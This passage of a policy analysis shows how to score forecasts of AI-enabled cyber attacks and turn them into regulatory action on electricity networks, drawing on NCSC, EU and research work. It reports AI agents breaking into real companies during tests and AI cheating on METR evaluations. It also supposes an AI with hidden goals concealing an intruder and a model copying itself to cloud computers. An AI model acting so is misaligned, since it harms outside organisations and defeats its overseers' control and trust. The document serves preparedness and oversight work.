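| NCSC, 2025: there is a remote chance that everyone will have AI for cyber defence by 2027 | 2.5% | Nowhere near | Below 0.001 |
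| NCSC, 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | 30% | Disputed | 0.49 or 0.09 |

The judgement about criminals deserves the most credit because it was specific and the NCSC described something very close to it 18 months later. Hardly anyone would have expected universal access to defensive AI, so correctly judging that it would not happen shows almost no skill. A team could raise its average score by filling its assessments with such easy judgements. The remedy is to compare its scores with those of a simple baseline, such as a forecast that nothing will change.

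The judgement on fully automated attacks is the hardest to score. In May 2025 the NCSC said such attacks were unlikely to be developed and that skilled people would need to stay "in the loop", though it gave no probability for the second claim. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do an estimated 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. People still made the main decisions, so the NCSC's judgement held.

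The events of summer 2026 are much harder to reconcile with the judgement. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Claude models broke into other real companies, with no person, skilled or not, directing them. Someone defending the judgement could answer that no hostile actor had launched the attacks and that they weren't "advanced". Martin reported that in most of that summer's cases, models from several developers got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

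The models had to devise new techniques for Zero Energy, which weakens the point about basic methods. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 to do this. But Zero Energy was a simulation, and the models only had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects such passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.

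AI was capable of a fully automated attack before the end of 2026 and had attacked real organisations unaided, but there is no public case of a hostile group using it for an advanced attack from start to finish. Since the NCSC wrote of the "development" of such attacks, not their use, it is probably fairer to count the event as having happened. The accompanying claim about skilled people has held up less well than the judgement itself because it left no room for doubt.

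That decision makes a large difference to the NCSC's average score over its four judgements in the table, which is about 0.15 if the event happened and about 0.05 if it didn't. Neither score is bad, and four judgements are too few to rank the NCSC against anyone else. It would also be unfair to call the judgement on automation a blunder, since we should expect some "unlikely" events to happen.

The 2024 assessment also included a table estimating how much AI would help each type of attacker over two years. It listed "minimal uplift" for skilled attackers in lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network) and none for novices. The 2025 spying campaign suggests that the estimate for skilled attackers was too low, because Claude collected passwords and used them to reach further systems. The table has no probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score, but a regulator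 should remember the error because its own blackout estimate depends on lateral movement.

### Judgements too vague to score

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. Incident counts alone can't settle whether it was right, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without AI. A 50% rise in "highly significant" incidents in the NCSC's 2025 review, which Jarnecki noted in a comment for the defence think tank RUSI, seemed to support the judgement, but nationally significant incidents fell sharply the year after. Even a perfect count could test a judgement about causes only if the NCSC had explained how it would separate AI's share.

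The period a count covers can be unclear. EconoTimes took the NCSC's figure of about 200 infrastructure incidents to cover the year to May 2026, while Computer Weekly gave the period as January to May. If Computer Weekly is right, the yearly rate would be more than twice as high. A team scoring a forecast about infrastructure incidents has to confirm the period with the NCSC first.

Other judgements are worded so that no outcome could prove them wrong. The NCSC's statement that keeping pace with frontier AI will "almost certainly" be critical to resilience for the decade to come is good advice phrased as a forecast. The Five Eyes agencies' timescale of "months" has no end date, and Martin pointed out in September that it was still unclear what the "fundamental transformation" would consist of. Such language may be right for a call to action aimed at company boards, but it should not be counted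 later as a successful forecast, whatever happens.

A team can still score some vague judgements if it defines them before looking at the outcome. One analyst writes down what would count as the event, and two others who haven't seen the evidence say whether they agree. For full automation, the definition might require a real victim, no human instructions after the start, and at least one technique that the attacker had to invent. If the analysts disagree, the team can publish a score for each reading. Ideally none of the three wrote the original judgement, because people tend to remember having meant whatever came true.

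### Warnings that prevent what they warn of

A correct warning can look wrong because people acted on it. After the Five Eyes statement, companies fixed software flaws unusually quickly. Horne pointed out in November that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 in a single month. If attacks then failed to rise, the agencies might have exaggerated, the patches might have worked, or it might have been too early to tell. The NCSC reported a rise in late November, which suggests that timing was at least part of the explanation.

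The electricity regulator's question partly deals with this, because it asks for the probability of a blackout if companies add no defences beyond those they have promised. If the regulator orders more, that condition no longer holds, and the team should cancel the forecast instead of scoring it. The team can still score its separate estimate of the probability with the new measures in place.

The team can learn more by forecasting the steps of an attack separately. Suppose it expects attempted intrusions at network companies to double and successful ones to rise by half. If attempts double but successes fall, the team was right about the attackers but underestimated the defences, which companies may have improved in response to the warning. If successes fall and attempts don't rise, better defences are a less convincing explanation, though attackers may have given up on targets they knew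 to be well protected. The team could also compare companies that installed the measures early with those that waited, but the early ones may already have been better run.

Warnings can also appear to come true without any rise in intrusions, because a company that has just read about AI agents may find and report an intruder it would once have missed.

The team should write down in advance what it would expect to see if the warning worked, because otherwise it could excuse any failed forecast by saying "we prevented it". For the blackout estimate, it might expect more intruders in office networks, with most of them stopped there, and fewer at the companies that patch fastest. If the records at the end of 2028 show hardly any intruders anywhere, including at companies that ignored the warning, the estimate was probably too high.

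## Using the assessment in regulatory decisions

The electricity regulator's team has estimated a 1–4% chance of a large blackout by the end of 2028, which the new security measures would roughly halve. Suppose the measures cost £40 million and such a blackout would do £400 million of damage. On average they would prevent only £2–8 million of damage, so the risk of a large blackout wouldn't justify the order by itself. The regulator might still have good reasons for the order, since the measures would also stop many smaller attacks. But it could start with something cheaper, such as testing AI agents against control machines at three more companies, and decide once it knows more.

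### Matching the action to the finding

If network companies know something the regulator doesn't, such as how many engineers can reroute power by hand, a request for information may be enough. If nobody knows, somebody has to run a new evaluation. Guidance suits dangers that companies would deal with if they knew how. It is quick to issue and easy to withdraw, but companies can ignore it.

Regulators have reason to investigate when a company may have broken a rule, and to change the rules when companies obey them but the danger remains. New rules usually take longest to make and are hardest to undo, so they need the strongest evidence. Preparing for an emergency limits the harm from an attack that other measures fail to prevent, but it doesn't make an attack less likely.

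Some findings call for several actions at once. In July 2026 the EU responded to AI's growing ability to find software flaws with an action plan on cybersecurity. A major flaw can sell for more than €1 million on the grey market, while AI can produce working attack code in minutes or hours for a fraction of what human experts cost, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. The Commission discussed the problem with member states, AI developers, industry and other countries.

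The right action also depends on how quickly the harm spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms and steady monitoring for slowly accumulating ones. If the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests and thresholds before anyone uses the system, and a way to shut the system down afterwards. An AI system that controls a company's switches belongs in this last group.

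Three findings might lead to action as follows. The evidence is real, but the signposts and responses are invented.

| Finding | Evidence | Signpost | Responsible body | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals may soon be able to break into office networks that nobody watches at night | GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 attempts, and open-weight models lag by four to seven months | An open-weight model solves Zero Energy | Electricity regulator | Order companies to watch for intruders round the clock within three months |
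| Developers' tests can harm outside organisations | Several developers disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026 | A developer reports another break-in | EU AI Office | Demand the records within two weeks, then decide whether to evaluate the model or investigate the company |
| Network equipment may rely on cryptography with secret weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and the NCSC called the discovery valid | The NCSC names an algorithm or brings forward its 2030 deadline | Electricity regulator, with the NCSC's advice | List where companies use cryptography now, and replace the affected equipment when the signpost trips |

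If the regulator waited for the signpost to trip before acting on office networks, attackers could use the new model for three months while companies hired staff. It could avoid this by issuing guidance now and saving the order for later. The list of cryptography must also be ready before its signpost trips, because companies would need it on the day the NCSC named an algorithm.

Each finding has one responsible body, even if others have an interest in it. If the regulator and the NCSC shared responsibility for the cryptography, each might wait for the other to act.

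### The EU's requests to Anthropic and OpenAI

The European Commission acted on the break-ins by AI agents after they happened, partly because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Before then, the AI Office could only hold what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers explained how they assessed and reduced risks.

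By 26 August, the Commission had asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia for information about safety, security and how they train their models. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) described this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act. Stanciuc reports that, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for more detail about the break-ins, including whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU.

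On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission did not confirm this. An investigation could end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but a fine could be many months away because the company can first respond in writing to preliminary findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces this procedure.

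Bloomberg's report came almost five months after the attack. At AISI's faster rate, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would have doubled in that time. Acting afterwards helps the Commission if a company challenges it in court, because it knows that the break-ins took place, and its questions may prevent another break-in. But it could have written many of those questions before July, because any threat model for loss of control would cover whether tests are isolated and how quickly somebody can stop an agent. If the Commission had prepared a standard list to send out whenever a developer reported a break-in, it might have saved several weeks.

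The AI Office also had few people for the work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request.

The Commission also has to be careful not to discourage disclosure. According to Soares, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a test, yet Bloomberg's report mentions only OpenAI and Anthropic. There may be good reasons for the difference. But if investigations fell mainly on the companies that searched their records most thoroughly, others would have a reason not to search theirs. Lower fines for companies that report promptly and completely would help.

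The investigations could still fail because of the dispute over whether the Act covers internal testing. People told Bloomberg that the break-ins might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If a court sided with the companies, acting on the same finding would require changing the rules.

### Stress-testing a draft order

A regulator with time to act before an incident can check a draft rule against several possible futures. *The Futures Toolkit*, GO-Science's guide to such methods, calls this "policy stress-testing". In a workshop based on the worksheet *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), organisers present the question, the scenarios and the policy options, then test each option in each scenario. GO-Science tells departments using its 2030 scenarios to ask whether a plan still works and where it fails, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five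 AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

Suppose the electricity regulator has drafted an order that every network company must use AI to watch its office network round the clock. A workshop might reach these conclusions:

| Scenario | Does the order work? | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Yes, because defenders with AI keep up with attackers | An attacker sometimes takes over the AI system itself |
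| Open Frontier | Partly | Attackers are generally ahead, so some get past it |
| Augmented Growth | Yes | Staff forget how to do the work without AI |
| Transformation Economy | Yes, until a supplier suspends its service | Most users depend on two developers, so many companies could lose protection at once |
| Take-Off | It may only seem to | An AI system with hidden goals could conceal an intruder |

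GO-Science also tells departments to look for changes that help in several scenarios. In this example, the obvious one is to keep some people and simpler tools that can spot an intruder without AI. GO-Science recommends separating what a department can do now from what depends on influencing others. The regulator could add this backup to the order immediately, but it has no power over AI suppliers, so it could only ask them to give more warning before they suspend a service.

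GO-Science also asks whether a proposal makes some futures more likely. This order would make a future like Transformation Economy more likely, because every network company would depend more on AI suppliers. A regulator that checked only how the order would hold up in each scenario would miss this effect.

### Backcasting and exercises

Backcasting starts with a desirable future and works back to the present, whereas stress-testing starts with a plan. In the workshop described in GO-Science's *Backcasting* (2024), participants build a timeline along a wall and add the key steps and the outside forces that could affect them. They then identify which steps are within Britain's control and which would be useful in several futures.

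The electricity regulator might want every network company to be able to run its network by hand for a week by January 2030. To be sure of this, it would need a full practice run in 2029, and the companies would need enough trained engineers by the end of 2028. The training would need funding, and Ofgem's next five-year allowances for local electricity networks begin in April 2028, so the regulator would have to settle the funding in 2027. That is within about a year, although the aim itself is three years away.

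A tabletop exercise tests whether people would know what to do in an emergency. The officials, engineers and suppliers who would have to respond meet in one room. An organiser reveals an incident in stages and asks at each stage what they would do, but nobody touches a live system. For example, the incident might be an AI supplier suspending its agents at every network company at 5 a.m. Participants might find that nobody has the supplier's night-time number, or that the regulator and the energy ministry each expect the other to call.

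These discoveries are useful only if somebody acts on them. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. The exercise showed that Britain couldn't cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. The organisers drew 22 lessons, but the government had not finished acting on many of them when COVID-19 arrived. For AI emergencies, Qiao and colleagues examined public information from 24 countries and found particularly clear gaps in cross-border exercises, incident reporting and learning from past emergencies.

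### Why people disagree about if-then thresholds

With an if-then threshold, a regulator decides both the trigger and the action in advance. This is attractive because nobody has to predict when a danger will arrive. For example, if an open-weight model solved AISI's simulation of control equipment, network companies would have to cut off contractors' remote access within a week. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that such triggers take effect automatically once senior officials have approved them, with a review of the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier has not tested this framework in practice.

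People still have to agree where the threshold lies, which depends partly on how long the response takes. Suppose a serious attack resembles a task that takes a skilled person 40 hours, and companies need nine months to train staff to deal with it. The threshold has to be low enough to leave those nine months:

| Doubling time of AI's task length | Threshold that leaves nine months |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 18 hours |
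| 4.7 months | 11 hours |
| 3 months | 5 hours |

Officials who agree completely about the danger and the response could therefore choose very different thresholds because they disagree about the pace of AI.

They may also disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A rule has to specify the test, the computing budget and the treatment of cheating. Otherwise, a company whose model is near the threshold can choose the method that keeps the model below it.

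A threshold based on training computation is easier to measure but goes out of date. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, if a model needed 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, developers could match it two years later with between 1/9 and 1/3,600 as many.

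Uncertainty about a threshold can also weaken cooperation. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points to climate research by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg. In their experiments, groups could avoid a shared loss by paying enough into a common fund. They usually succeeded when they knew fairly precisely how much was enough, and usually failed when they didn't. AI companies have a similar problem. Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has made any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that others can verify. This is understandable for one company, but if every company adopted the same condition, there might be no slowdown at all.

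Some thresholds also come too late. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, and argues that governments may not recognise a point of no return in time, so they should act early to keep their options open. The argument is strongest when acting early has few downsides and the harm would be permanent, as with the release of a dangerous open-weight model, which nobody can recall. It is weaker for an order to hire more night staff, because a regulator that issues the order a month late can still catch up.

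### The August 2026 pilot of capability-based planning

Capability-based planning starts by asking what a government would need to be able to do in an emergency. "Capability" here means the government's, not an AI model's. Defence and civil-emergency planners already use the method, and Mengesha and colleagues tried it for AI. One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what law would let that agency order a shutdown.

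The researchers chose four classes of threat and described each by three axes, every one of which has two possible values:

| Class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many actors have the AI; the harm is tangible or intangible; AI has or hasn't begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | The outcome is intended or not; the actor has a legitimate right to use the AI or not; AI acts alone or a person approves |
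| AI and biology | The outcome is intended or not; the actor has a legitimate right to use the AI or not; few or many actors have it |
| AI and cyber attacks | The outcome is intended or not; few or many actors have the AI; AI acts alone or a person approves |

Three two-way axes give eight combinations, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each one. With eight for each of the four classes, there should be 32 scenarios, although the paper elsewhere gives totals of 28 and 29. The researchers used the axes to avoid the bias of an older American planning set, in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism. But when several scenarios fitted a combination, they picked the most severe, so the set isn't a fair sample of what might happen.

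Next they listed 65 things a government might need to do, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployed AI systems". For each scenario, a rater asked three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and gave two scores from one to three:

| Rating | Question |
|---|---|
| Applicable (gate) | Does the scenario create a need for this? |
| Deployable (gate) | Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? |
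| Necessary (gate) | Would the response fail without it? |
| Effectiveness (scale) | How much would it change the outcome? |
| Externalities (scale) | How much harm would it do to other people? |

The researchers kept the scales coarse because they had so few raters, and wrote down their reasons before giving scores. They then compared five decision rules:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
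|---|---|
| No-regret | helps without doing severe harm to others |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis without doing severe harm to others |
| Do-no-harm | helps and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | helps and has no substitute in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Most of the rules ranked the capabilities similarly, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing deployed AI systems ranked first. It met the rule in 32% of scenarios, compared with only 4% for mobilising institutions. Coordination seems to help in most emergencies but rarely ends one by itself.

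If the order is similar under most rules, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on its goals. The evidence for this similarity is still thin. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Some of the agreement between the rules also follows from their definitions, because any case that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule also passes the no-regret rule. The worst-case rule covered only seven scenarios, none about cyber attacks, whose severity the researchers hadn't rated.

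A potentially more useful result is that a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute. If that is right, a government that has most of the capabilities might still fail. But these ratings are informed guesses, since no government has ever had to respond to such an event.

A complete study, with 28 scenarios and 65 capabilities, would require a rater to consider 1,820 pairs and answer up to five questions about each. The electricity regulator could manage a smaller version with four scenarios and six capabilities. A group of engineers could probably rate the resulting 24 pairs in a day.

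### Preparing widely or ranking by likelihood

Mengesha and colleagues oppose an approach they call "predict-then-act", in which officials rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Their main example is influenza, which topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The plans didn't cover a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 does. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

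This is a strong argument against planning for a single version of an emergency but a weaker one against ranking, because the register correctly had a pandemic at the top. A government could have kept the ranking and planned for several kinds of pandemic, including one with silent spread.

Ranking also becomes more valuable when money is short. Suppose the electricity regulator can afford only one of two measures. The first would prevent £200 million of damage in each of three scenarios with a 1% chance. The second would prevent £400 million in one scenario with a 10% chance. A regulator that only counted scenarios would choose the first measure, but on average that measure would prevent £6 million of damage, compared with £40 million for the second.

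Even if supporters of wide preparation reply that nobody knows whether the chance is 10%, the regulator doesn't need an exact figure, because the second measure is better whenever the chance is above 1.5%. At 1%, it would prevent only £4 million on average and would be the worse choice. Leaving the scenarios unweighted doesn't avoid the problem, because the choice of scenarios then becomes a hidden weighting, as Mengesha and colleagues admit. A set with eight scenarios about biology and one about ransomware would favour vaccines over backups.

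A sensible compromise is to judge cheap measures by the number of scenarios in which they help, and expensive ones by how likely those scenarios are. Naming a lead agency for each kind of emergency costs almost nothing and helps in most scenarios, so the regulator can justify it without a probability. For a £40 million order, the regulator should make its best estimate of the likelihood, even if that estimate is poor.

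### Warnings that nobody owns

A good assessment can still change nothing if no official has to respond to it. Britain tests its ability to handle emergencies through a National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities. But Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what AI emergencies would require across departments. Xavier warns that public bodies whose senior officials don't take clear responsibility tend to swing between using AI too little and experimenting without control.

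The electricity regulator can assign every finding to a named official, who must reply in writing by a set date. The official may reply that no action will be taken because the measure costs more than the damage, and others can challenge that reason more easily than they could challenge silence. If the finding is another body's responsibility, the official should get that body to accept it before closing the entry.

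### Pressure to soften or inflate a judgement

An official may want to soften a finding because it would cost companies money or show that an earlier decision was wrong. Others may want to inflate it, since alarming threats attract budgets and attention. Even a small change to an estimate can reverse a decision. For example, if a measure is worth adopting only when the chance of a threat occurring is above 10%, moving the estimate from 8% to 12% would justify the measure, although analysts might honestly give either figure.

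Most people who make an assessment sound more certain than the evidence allows probably don't think they are being dishonest. In 2004 the Butler review found that the judgements in the British government's dossier on Iraq's weapons went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, and that the dossier left out warnings about how thin that intelligence was.

The team's change log can expose such changes if it covers drafts as well as published versions and records who made each change. Analysts who disagree should be able to attach a short note.

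### Publication and secrecy

Attackers can use a published assessment to find weaknesses. Mengesha and colleagues considered this risk for a public list of gaps in governments' preparations and concluded that the benefits of publishing were greater. Their scenarios come from published sources, their list describes government functions instead of methods of attack, and they think an adversary could work out the gaps anyway. This reasoning is convincing for a general finding that no agency is in charge of AI emergencies, but much less so for a list of network companies that have nobody on duty at night, which a ransomware group could use immediately.

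Secrecy also has drawbacks. The UK government published its report on Exercise Cygnus only in 2020, after a newspaper obtained a leaked copy. Doctors and local officials who might have pressed ministers to act on its lessons therefore couldn't read it until the pandemic had begun.

The electricity regulator could publish its question, method, assumptions and overall estimate, but withhold company names and the details of weaknesses. A few outside experts could check the withheld material in confidence, as with a secret test. The regulator could also set a date for publishing each weakness, soon after the deadline for companies to fix it, which would give them a reason to finish on time.

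Mengesha and colleagues point out that allies can exchange scenarios without the usual classification problems if the scenarios contain threat models and no secret intelligence. A Dutch or Irish regulator could run the same exercise as its British counterpart and compare results, without either regulator having to reveal which of its companies did badly.
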